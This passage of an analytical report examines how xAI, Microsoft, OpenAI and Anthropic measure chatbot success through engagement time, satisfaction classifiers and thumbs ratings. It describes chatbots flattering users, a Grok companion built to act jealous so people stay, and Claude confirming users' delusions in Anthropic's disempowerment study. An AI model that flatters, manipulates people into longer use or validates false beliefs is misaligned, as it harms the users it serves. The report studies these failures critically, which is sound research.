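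Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook data scientist, thought the goal was too low. He argued that a platform should look for experiences people find explicitly positive and offer more of those, which is much harder than making content they don't regret.

Musk also had a financial reason to count time, because advertisers pay for an hour of use whether or not the user regrets it. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2023, he said that people spent 120 to 130 million hours a day on Twitter and that the company earned five or six cents per hour, which he hoped to raise to as much as 25 cents (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to monetize 'human attention per day'*). At 125 million hours a day, earning 25 cents per hour would raise annual revenue from about $2.5 billion to $11.4 billion.

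By January 2024 Musk was publicizing a total without the adjective, announcing "incredible usage growth" and a seven-day average of 360.7 billion user-seconds. If this is a daily figure, it equals about 100 million hours, fewer than the 120 to 130 million he had claimed ten months earlier. The two figures may not be comparable, because the later one covered only the Android and iOS apps and the earlier one may have included the website. Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*, adds that the week fell during the holidays, when people had more time for their phones.

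Musk called user-seconds the "hardest to game", and a source at X told Robison that the metric excludes bots, which add to counts of active users just by being logged in. This makes it harder for outsiders to inflate the numbers, but the company can still add seconds by making its product slower or harder to stop using.

The Post described user active seconds as new and did not connect it to X's figure. The connection is a reasonable inference because the names are nearly the same and Musk had merged X into xAI in March 2025. The Post did not mention regret when it described the Grok metric.

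### Grok's users and their hours

Grok has grown since then, although the early counts differ. TIME (2025) reported at least 35.1 million monthly users in August 2025, while Sherwood News, summarizing a New York Times report from about the same time, put the figure at 64 million. They probably counted users differently. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, used the same definition for two dates in its stock market filing. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports a 31% rise, from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million on 31 March 2026.

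These are users of "Grok AI features" among the 550 million people who use Grok or X each month, so they may include people who use Grok only within X. Of Grok's users, 1.6% subscribe, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's in 2025, according to Fortune. The filing separately lists 4.4 million subscribers to X's premium tiers.

Outside estimates of time spent on Grok cover minutes per day rather than session length. In its *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*, the app data firm Apptopia reports that the top 10% of Grok's users by time spent averaged about 58 minutes a day in the second quarter of 2025 and nearly two hours in the first quarter of 2026. Apptopia concludes that Grok is turning casual users into committed ones. But the top 10% may be largely different people in the two periods, so the average could have risen because Grok attracted new heavy users, even if no one increased their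 use. The share of American users who left fell from 45% to 36% over the same period, which does suggest that more people found a reason to stay.

Two recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar activity made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, Grace Kay and Theo Wayt reported in The Information in June 2026 (quoted in Gruber, 2026). "Traffic" could mean requests or data, and a video uses far more data than a chat. Herald Business, which summarized the report, adds that users also sent such requests to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper. According to SpaceX's filing, Grok generated 10 billion images a month, or about 85 per monthly user, so a minority of very heavy users probably accounts for much of the traffic.

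### Did the metric cause the changes?

The metric is responsible for Grok's growth only if it led xAI to loosen its rules and the looser rules brought in users. The usage figures are relevant only to the second condition. Even if every new user came for pornography, xAI might have allowed it without tracking user active seconds.

That second step is plausible but uncertain. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that daily downloads in the first 19 days of January 2026 were 72% higher than in the same days of December. The image editor had just become available to everyone on X, but the scandal had also put Grok in the news around the world.

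For the first step, the Post relied on timing and on employees' understanding of Musk's aims. But staff received the waiver weeks before Musk officially left his government job, and the Post describes his campaign for active seconds as starting after he left. The turn toward sexual content may therefore have come before the campaign, although Musk was already visibly present at xAI in early spring.

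Musk may also have wanted the metric and the looser rules independently, both to catch up with ChatGPT. Or he may have loosened the rules because he opposed them on principle. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Grok had been designed to be vulgar since its launch in 2023. This explanation fits the explicit images well but Ani's jealousy less well, since a model can be uncensored without being designed to keep people from leaving.

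Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, who worked on xAI's post-training team, has sued the company, saying it fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. Someone in that job could well know whether the reward signals included time spent, but news reports of the suit do not mention the metric.

### What a target of seconds rewards

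Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot why their dishwasher won't drain. A direct model takes 2 minutes with each person. A chatty model adds questions and anecdotes and takes 6 minutes. The next day, the company asks how much of that time they regret, and they say 10% for the direct model and 50% for the chatty one.

| Per 100 people (all numbers invented) | Direct model | Chatty model |
|---|---|---|
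| Minutes of use | 200 | 600 |
| Dishwashers fixed | 90 | 70 |
| Regretted minutes | 20 | 300 |
| Unregretted minutes | 180 | 300 |
| Unregretted minus regretted minutes | 160 | 0 |

The chatty model wins by three to one on a time target, and the 30 people whose dishwashers are still full of water may come back and add more minutes. Musk's original refinement would not have fixed this, because the chatty model also wins on unregretted minutes. The direct model would win only if the company subtracted regretted minutes from unregretted ones, or compared the models by the share of time people regret.

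Time is a better measure of success for role-play and other entertainment, where someone who stays for two hours may have got what they came for. Those uses may make up most of Grok's traffic. But a lonely person who wanted to stop after 20 minutes might also stay for two hours because they felt guilty about leaving an AI companion that acts jealous.

Average time per user can also rise while users are leaving. Apptopia estimates that American daily users of X spent just over 30 minutes a day there in early 2026, up from 26 a year earlier, while the share of users leaving had risen every quarter for two years, from 14% to 20%. A total such as the one Musk published in 2024 doesn't have this problem, because it no longer includes the minutes of people who quit.

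For xAI, as for OpenAI, longer conversations raise computing costs without raising what a subscriber pays. Social Media Today interprets the filing as leaving open the possibility of ads in Grok, which would make long conversations more profitable. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok Bot, a newer product, had 800,000 paid weekly users, and that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue.

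## Microsoft and OpenAI: using a model to judge whether a conversation succeeded

A company that wants to reward solved problems instead of long conversations needs to know which problems its chatbot solved. Microsoft and OpenAI have both used a language model to read conversations and judge how they went. Microsoft made the result a target for its Copilot chatbot. OpenAI used a similar judgment in a study of ChatGPT, but nothing published shows that it uses that judgment to tune the model.

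### Copilot's successful sessions

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, explained in April 2025 how he judged Copilot. His division tracked daily and weekly active users, distribution and "usage intensity", but he cared more about another figure. "I really, really focus the team on SSR, the rate of successful sessions," he told Reuters, as reported by Dastin (2025), in *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*. An AI model assessed users' sentiment from anonymized logs and helped determine the rate:

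SSR = sessions judged successful ÷ all sessions judged

Suleyman said that SSR had risen "dramatically" in four months, "and that's what we optimize for". He declined to give the rate or any other Copilot figure.

Suleyman's explanation describes something closer to a measure of satisfaction than of task success, despite the name. He said that when software companies got less feedback from users, the time people spent with a product or the problems they could solve with it were crude "proxies for quality". Now, he said, a company can "extract the sentiment" from its logs. He therefore treated users' feelings as better evidence of quality than either time spent or problems solved. The difference between satisfaction and success hardly matters for a dinner recipe, but it does matter when people feel good about an answer that harms them.

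SSR also depends heavily on how Microsoft treats people who leave without comment, as most did in *WildFeedback*. Suppose that of 100 sessions, 10 end with thanks, 5 with a complaint and 85 in silence. SSR is 67% if Microsoft leaves out the silent sessions, 95% if it counts them as successes and 10% if it counts them as failures. A model could instead judge a silent session by whether the answer fits the question, but it would then no longer be measuring the user's sentiment.

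Copilot's tone may explain part of the rise. Microsoft had announced a friendlier voice for it the previous autumn, and users may well reply more warmly to a friendly chatbot even if it solves no more of their problems.

Suleyman's statement is still more explicit than anything OpenAI has said about its top measure, because it makes SSR a goal for his team. He did not say whether Microsoft also used SSR as a reward signal in training or to pick the winning version of the model in A/B tests.

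### How to build a satisfaction classifier

Microsoft's researchers had already published a method for judging satisfaction in the web version of Copilot, called Supervised Prompting for User Satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR). Suleyman did not say whether SSR uses SPUR, but SPUR is the best public guide to how Microsoft approaches the problem.

The method needs conversations already labeled satisfied or dissatisfied. As Microsoft describes it, a language model reads these conversations and picks out what users wrote that revealed their reaction. The model then condenses the most common patterns into two rubrics, one of ten signs of satisfaction and one of ten signs of dissatisfaction. Finally, it scores new conversations against both rubrics. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes a scoring prompt of this type, which has the model list the matching rubric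 items, choose "SAT" or "DSAT", and give a confidence between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason.

Satisfied Copilot users typically praised the response, while dissatisfied ones expressed frustration or changed the subject after a mistake. Changing the subject is a likely source of error, because people also do it when they have what they need.

Microsoft tested the method on conversations in which the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision (the share of its "satisfied" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of satisfied users it finds):

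F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They calculated F1 for dissatisfied users in the same way and averaged the two, giving more weight to the larger group.

| Method | Weighted F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Open-source reward models | 17.8 |
| ASAP, the best earlier method based on numerical representations of text | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 without a rubric | 74.1 |
| GPT-4 with the rubrics | 77.4 |

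Most of the performance came from GPT-4 itself, since the rubrics added only 3.3 points. Their main benefit is that developers can see which signs led to a verdict, whereas a reward model gives only a number.

Microsoft concluded that reward models can't substitute for measuring user satisfaction, because they usually learn from the preferences of people who weren't in the conversation. That is a good reason for caution, but the reward models' score of 17.8 exaggerates the problem. A classifier would get the same score by putting every conversation into one category that held about 35% of them. The reward models may have ranked conversations reasonably well and still scored badly because the researchers set the cutoff between satisfied and dissatisfied in the wrong place.

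The test also covers only the few people who press the buttons, so its results may not apply to other users. A rubric written for one product may not work for another. The cybersecurity company Check Point notes on its blog that a booked flight is a good sign for a travel agency's chatbot and a poor one for a general-purpose chatbot. It adds that SPUR's developers used more than 1,000 labelled conversations for each system. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tried SPUR on three other collections of dialogues and added a neutral category. SPUR's scores fell to between 32 and 67, depending on the collection and the measure of accuracy. Some of that drop comes from the neutral category, which SPUR was not designed to predict.

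### Novices, experts and harder tasks

Microsoft later used a 20-question rubric in its Semantic Telemetry project, which classifies Copilot conversations by topic, difficulty and the user's expertise. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* reports that in August and September 2024, novices were the least satisfied group regardless of how expert the chatbot seemed. Experts were satisfied only when the chatbot's expertise matched their own.

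This is mildly reassuring about flattery, because the people it could most easily fool did not appear highly satisfied with Copilot. But language models inferred the user's expertise, the chatbot's expertise and the user's satisfaction from the same conversations. A user who writes "I don't get it, this makes no sense" might seem both inexpert and dissatisfied because of that one sentence. An independent test of users' knowledge would show whether the pattern is real.

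Satisfaction also depends on what people ask for. In Microsoft's earlier research, partly finishing a task that involved creating something raised satisfaction more than twice as much as partly finishing one that involved understanding something. The mix of tasks can change quickly. Among novices, complex tasks rose from 36% of chats in January 2024 to 67% in August. If Copilot had succeeded in 80% of complex chats and 70% of simple ones in both months, that change alone would have raised novices' success rate from 73.6% to 76.7%. To tell whether a new model is better, Microsoft would have to compare it with the old one on the same mix of tasks, or randomly assign users to the two models.

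Microsoft presents its classifiers as "early indicators" of engagement rather than treating satisfaction as a replacement for it. It reports that people who bring complex, professional tasks are more likely to keep using the chatbot. In a sample of 45,000 users from May 2024, those with at least four sessions a week did the most work of this kind. Useful answers may have brought them back, or people with demanding jobs may have needed a chatbot more often.

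### The user's next message in ChatGPT

OpenAI's classifier, described in the working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), relies on less evidence. The model estimates the quality of an exchange by looking at what the user wrote next, and labels the exchange good, bad or unknown. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the paper's main analysis took one user message from each of 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025.

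| | Good exchanges per bad one | Good share, leaving out unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All topics, late 2024 | about 3 | about 75% |
| All topics, July 2025 | over 4 | over 80% |
| Self-expression | over 7 | over 87% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
| Multimedia | 1.7 | 63% |

The rise over time does not seem to come from people moving to easier topics. Multimedia has the worst ratio, and eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025) notes that multimedia use jumped after OpenAI introduced new image tools in 2025. That shift should have lowered the average. Better models are a natural explanation for the rise, but flattery is another, because the default model in July 2025 was still the sycophantic GG version of GPT-4o.

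The differences between topics also partly reflect how soon people notice a bad answer. Bad code fails when someone runs it, and a picture of a hand with six fingers looks wrong at once. Self-expression covers relationships, reflection, games and role-play, where there is often no right answer. A bad suggestion about a marriage may take months to do harm.

The same problem affects the paper's finding that messages in which people ask for information or advice got better ratings than those in which they give ChatGPT something to do. OpenAI, in *How people are using ChatGPT*, takes this as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. That may be true, but people can complain about a faulty spreadsheet in their next message, whereas they usually haven't tried faulty advice by then.

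The researchers checked the classifier against users' own ratings. National Review quotes their conclusion that requests for information and advice scored higher with both the classifier and "direct user feedback". This agreement is evidence that the classifier detects what users like, but not that the advice was right, because the thumbs-up and the written "great, thanks" come from the same user, who may not know whether the advice is right.

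Human judges were a weaker check. They labelled 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and hardly agreed with one another about quality, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.46 for a conversation's topic and 0.13 for its quality. If judges would agree on 40% of conversations by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed on about 48%. People who disagree this often can't establish how accurate a classifier is.

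Using a million messages partly makes up for the classifier's errors, because random mistakes tend to average out. Random mistakes also make topics look more alike than they are, so the true gap between self-expression and multimedia may be even wider. But a large sample doesn't correct systematic mistakes. If people are more polite when they discuss their feelings than when they debug code, and the classifier mistakes politeness for satisfaction, it will overrate emotional conversations.

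*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) sorts users' replies to a chatbot's answers into four categories, including acceptance and challenge, but warns that this method can't detect checks people make elsewhere. A user who looks up a drug dose on a hospital's website and finds that the chatbot was right may seem to have accepted the answer without checking it. One human coder audited the study's classifier using cases the classifier had assigned to a category. This kind of audit can find wrong labels but can't show how many cases the classifier missed.

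OpenAI published this work as economic research and cited the results in its announcement as evidence of ChatGPT's value. Neither the announcement nor the accounts of the paper mention using the quality classifier in post-training or to choose between models. Using it for either would be one obvious way to act on OpenAI's claim that it cares whether users got what they came for. But a score based on the next message covers perhaps a minute, and the company also said it wanted to measure usefulness over the long term.

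### A tenant who says thanks

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been broken for three weeks, and he asks a chatbot whether he should stop paying rent. If the reply flatters him by saying he is right to stand up for himself and should keep the money, he writes, "Thanks, that's exactly what I needed." If the reply plainly warns that he could be evicted for this in many places, and suggests writing to the landlord and calling a tenants' advice line, he writes, "So I just have to freeze?"

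A classifier that relies on sentiment counts the first session as a success and the second as a failure. Two months later, the first tenant may have an eviction notice and the second a working boiler, but neither is likely to return to the conversation to report what happened. Invented figures for 100 such tenants per model illustrate how much the measures can differ.

| Per 100 tenants (all numbers invented) | Flattering model | Plain model |
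|---|---|---|
| Leave satisfied | 85 | 65 |
| Count as successful sessions | 85 | 65 |
| Received sound advice | 30 | 90 |
| Have heating and no eviction notice after two months | 40 | 70 |

The flattering model's success rate is 20 points higher, but 30 fewer of its users end up warm and housed. If such conversations make up 2% of all sessions, they add 0.4 points to its overall rate. That could decide a close comparison between two versions, although users who find flattery irritating might lower the model's rate by more than that.

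A better judge could catch the mistake by assessing the advice as well as the tenant's mood. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, mixes these two kinds of evidence in its instructions for a model judge. They list correct information as one sign that the chatbot satisfied the user's intention, and a remark such as "Thanks" as another, but don't cover cases where the user is grateful for incorrect information. A company could tell its judge to ignore gratitude, and a current model has probably learned enough tenancy law to spot the danger. But if the judge is the same model as the chatbot, or a closely related one, it may make the same mistake.

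Training on the judge's verdicts would make its errors more harmful. A judge that wrongly passes one bad answer in ten does limited damage if the company uses it only to calculate a monthly average. A model trained on its verdicts would learn to write more of the bad answers that pass, much as Meta AI learned to say goodbye too often. In its post on SPUR, Microsoft illustrates an "improvement process" that takes a conversation with a dissatisfied user and produces better responses. Microsoft doesn't specify whether that process includes training, so the post shows only that Microsoft intended the classifier to help change Copilot's answers.

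### Asking experts, or asking again later

Expert review would catch the tenant's problem on the day of the conversation. If a housing adviser costs $90 an hour and needs ten minutes per conversation, each review costs $15. To reliably distinguish a chatbot that gives sound advice 75% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, a company would need about 1,100 reviews of each. The comparison would cost about $33,000, which Microsoft could easily afford for a major release but perhaps not for every small update in every field. A model judge that reads 3,000 tokens at $1 per million costs 0.3 cents per conversation, one five-thousandth of the cost of an expert review. It would be sensible to use the model judge on every conversation and have experts check a random sample, including conversations the judge rated successful.

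The company could then correct the model's figures with the formula:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes it recognizes + (1 − true rate) × share of failures it passes

For example, if the true success rate is 70%, a judge that recognizes 85% of successes and mistakenly passes 30% of failures will report 68.5%. If a warmer chatbot leads the same judge to pass 50% of failures, the reported rate rises to 74.5% even though the chatbot solves no more problems. To notice this, experts would have to repeat their review for each new model, because the judge's error rate changes with the chatbot's manner.

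A less obvious drawback is the loss of privacy, because a housing adviser has to read a conversation to assess it. OpenAI emphasized that no researcher read users' messages for its study, and Microsoft restricted its de-identified logs to approved researchers. Companies could ask users for permission, but people who agree may have less sensitive problems than those who refuse.

Experts could focus on subjects where bad advice does the most harm. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which examines real conversations from four countries, uses a small OpenAI model to sort messages into twelve health-related intents, from questions about symptoms to medical paperwork. One of its authors labelled 100 messages without seeing the model's choices. A company could use a similar filter to send conversations about symptoms to doctors for review and have a model judge those about paperwork.

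Even a doctor can judge only the advice, and the user may have ignored it. To learn what happened, the company has to follow up later. It could ask the tenant after two months, "Did you get the boiler fixed?" If 5% of people reply, it must contact 22,000 users of each model to get 1,100 answers. Evicted tenants may be less likely to reply than those who are still at home, which would make both models look better than they are, and would probably inflate the worse model's results more.

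Waiting is the bigger obstacle for a company that updates its chatbot every month, but Microsoft wouldn't have to wait before every release. It could survey users of several older versions of Copilot two months after their conversations and check whether the versions with a higher SSR had also solved more problems. If they had, Microsoft could rely more on SSR in future. If the correlation disappeared for health, law or relationships, Microsoft would know that SSR is misleading on those topics. The surveys would also provide some early evidence about longer-term effects on users, such as dependence on the chatbot, but those effects need separate trials.

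### Copilot's later record

Suleyman also expected people to return to Copilot because it would remember them. In Big Technology's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, he called memory the "number one feature" for enabling a different type of use, because users would know that what they had put into the last session wasn't wasted. Memory can improve answers, which should raise SSR. It also makes switching to another chatbot harder, which can raise retention even among people who are no longer impressed.

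Copilot was less popular than Microsoft had hoped. Reports described consumer use as flat, and in March 2026 Microsoft changed the product's leadership. Suleyman was still the company's AI chief in June, when he told Semafor that he spoke daily with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about an all-hands effort to catch up. Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* describes the aim as making the product "feel like the fastest way to get work done". A chatbot that meets this aim would probably reduce the time people spend on each task, although the word "feel" means that success is again judged by the user's impression.

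Microsoft's shares had fallen 16% since the start of the year, partly because investors had doubts about Copilot's user base. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at UBS, said he didn't think Microsoft had "reached a penetration rate to satisfy Wall Street". Microsoft's assistant for businesses is also called Copilot, so his remark may not be about consumers.

None of this shows that SSR was a bad target. ChatGPT had a long head start, and a success rate covers only people who open Copilot, so it can't explain why others never try it. Measuring the effect of choosing SSR would require comparing Copilot with a version that Microsoft had tuned for something else. Weak growth is also compatible with the dramatic improvement Suleyman reported, because the success rate can rise when users who often have unsuccessful sessions leave. Suppose Copilot succeeds in 80% of 800 sessions with one group of users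 and in 40% of 200 sessions with another, for an overall rate of 72%. If the second group leaves, the rate rises to 80%, even though Copilot has lost a fifth of its sessions.

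## Anthropic: rejecting engagement as a goal

In writing, Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in rejecting engagement as a goal. It says that measures of how long people use a chatbot and how often they return can conflict with helping them, whereas OpenAI treats daily and weekly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic has also published evidence that users of its chatbot, Claude, give better ratings to some conversations that may be bad for them. It has disclosed much less about how it uses such ratings in training or chooses between versions of Claude.

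### The trusted friend in Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude with the help of a long document about the character it wants the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It also asks Claude not to flatter people, or foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself", when this isn't in their genuine interest.

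Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer probably does. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. On this view, repeat use can be a good sign, as Turley argues at OpenAI, but only when people return because they benefit from it.

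Endorsement on reflection is close to the absence of regret that Musk wanted to count at Twitter, and just as hard to measure. The constitution also sets no threshold for "excessive". In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticize the constitution for leaving its ethical terms undefined and recommend anchoring them in human rights law. Their criticism is fair, but human rights law probably wouldn't settle whether ten conversations in a week about an ex-boyfriend are too many.

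The constitution is better evidence of Anthropic's intent than a slogan because the company uses it in training, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The document also describes Claude's commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, so by its standards Claude would also fail if people stopped using it.

### The argument against advertising

On 4 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its ads test, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* first argues that people reveal more to a chatbot than they would in a search query, and that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal.

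If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits. An assistant with ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something, and the user couldn't easily tell whether that had influenced the advice.

OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence answers is meant to address that objection. But Anthropic argues that even ads displayed separately would give a company a reason to increase how long people spend chatting and how often they return. Those measures can diverge from helpfulness, because the most useful conversation might be a short one. Developers also don't fully understand how models turn the goals they are given into behaviour, so the effects of an advertising goal would be hard to predict. Finally, advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it, as Hitzig expected it to at OpenAI.

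The argument about incentives is sound, but Anthropic promised only not to carry ads. It did not promise to ignore time spent or return visits when it trains models, chooses releases or sets goals. It also left open the possibility of changing its ad policy, writing that it would be transparent about its reasons "should we need to revisit this approach".

The pledge was also marketing. PPC Land reports that, at the same time, Anthropic launched a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign against ads in ChatGPT. The campaign is a reason to doubt Anthropic's motive, but it also makes the promise more credible, because Anthropic would look foolish if it mocked a competitor on television and later ran ads in its own chatbot.

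### What subscriptions and tokens reward

Anthropic wrote that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That is too strong, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells subscriptions and so also benefits when users keep coming back. In an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes named user retention as one of two figures investors need in order to understand the business. How much Anthropic gains from one more answer depends on how the user pays.

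| How the user pays | Effect of one more answer on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Free plan | Adds cost, but may help persuade the user to subscribe |
| Subscription, well below the usage limit | Adds cost |
| Subscription, near the usage limit | Adds cost, but may lead to a dearer plan |
| By the token | Adds revenue |

As at OpenAI, a longer conversation with most subscribers only adds cost. The exception is people who keep reaching their usage limit, because they may upgrade. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, the Pro plan costs $20 a month and the Max plans cost $100 or $200, so someone who upgrades from Pro to Max pays five or ten times as much. Some of these upgraders will be programmers with a deadline. Others may depend on Claude emotionally, and Anthropic's own research found such users who were distressed about message limits.

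Anthropic charges for some usage by the token, which gives it a financial incentive to lengthen answers. This is the closest it comes to an advertiser's interest in how long people spend on a product. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, lengthening an answer from 500 tokens to 1,000 earns another cent. Most of this revenue comes from companies and developers rather than people chatting, but a model that learned to be wordy for one group could also be wordy with the other. The main restraint is that business customers watch their bills and can switch to a competitor.

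### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's most useful evidence on approval and wellbeing comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

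A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects, and rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | Claude becomes the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
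| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in many areas of life |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Among the severe ratings, reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

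The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of some kind varied by topic, from about 8% for relationships and lifestyle to about 5% for healthcare and less than 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of use. Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with what the user already believed than by inventing facts, which was rare. Most of the conversations in which it agreed in this way escalated. In some, people described ordinary coincidences as signs of surveillance, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED".

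The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that seemed not to be their own, such as sending a romantic message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it immediately and wrote "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the study could count only harm that appeared in the transcript.

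The ratings are less precise than these decimals suggest. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would meet it whenever the human chose anything except "severe". The conversations also took place the month before Anthropic published its constitution, so they can't show whether that version of the constitution has changed Claude's behaviour.

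### Higher approval for riskier conversations

To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a second dataset of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations overall. This held for all three kinds of potential and across topics.

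Among conversations where harm had already happened, those in which users had adopted false beliefs also had above-average approval. Those in which users had acted against their values had much lower approval, largely because the researchers identified many of them by the user's regret. Thumbs ratings can therefore help a company detect harm that users notice while they are still chatting, but the company may mistake harm they don't notice for success.

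This is a serious problem for any reward based on thumbs-up. Suppose 80% of ordinary conversations get a thumbs-up and 90% of risky ones do (both figures are invented). The odds of approval are then 4 to 1 for ordinary conversations and 9 to 1 for risky ones. A scoring model trained on these ratings could learn that features typical of risky conversations more than double the odds of approval. Reinforcement learning would then make the chatbot produce more of those features, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users.

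But the higher approval doesn't prove that Claude's behaviour caused it. Suppose only people who want reassurance have risky conversations, and they give a thumbs-up 90% of the time whether Claude takes their side or questions it. Those conversations would again have 90% approval, even though taking sides hadn't raised it. Comparing conversations on the same topic doesn't rule this out, because some people who ask about relationships want reassurance more than others do. If generous raters explain the higher approval, a reward based on thumbs ratings might do little harm, since training compares different answers to the same person, and a generous rater would approve of them all. It would still do harm if the scoring model attributed the high ratings to Claude's words instead of the user's generosity.

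The researchers came closer to a causal test by examining which answers a preference model rewards. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a chatbot to substitute its judgment for the user's, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. Picking from more answers did not substantially change the share that supported disempowerment. The preference model therefore did not show the strong preference for such answers that users' ratings suggest, but it did not counteract that preference either.

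One of the researchers' examples shows that the labels are debatable. A tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The researchers classify the first as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored it almost a point higher. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the first answer would be preferred about 73% of the time. Many people would also prefer it, because the user had asked for a decision about lunch. Some of the extra approval in the real data may likewise come from people who wanted a direct answer and got a good one.

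Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Training on approval may have made the new models more accommodating. The rise could also have occurred because better models gave users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause. Anthropic could learn more by giving its older and newer models the same messages and comparing the answers.

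### Feedback and A/B tests at Anthropic

Describing how companies in general train assistants, Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback remains central to post-training, alongside artificial examples generated from documents such as the constitution. They do not say whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude's responses have ever served as a reward or helped train the preference model they tested. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, which made the study possible but would also make training on them easier.

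Anthropic has published even less about A/B tests than OpenAI, whose post-mortem on GPT-4o at least listed the kinds of user data it compares before a release. The post on advertising doesn't mention A/B tests, and neither does the study's account of training. Paleka's argument about selection without a reward signal also applies to Anthropic, and Paleka used Claude Code as an example.

Anthropic describes one safeguard that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. *Societal Impacts* names sycophancy as a metric Anthropic already uses to judge Claude, and the company has separately published results from its tests of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide. A sycophancy test could guard against a model that wins approval by flattering people, but how much it protects users depends on whether a bad result can stop a release that they like.

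Outside researchers have checked some of Anthropic's data but not its training. Two of the four researchers behind the disempowerment study work outside the company, and they published their rating instructions so others can try them on other chatbots. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but could not block unwelcome findings (Anthropic, 2026).

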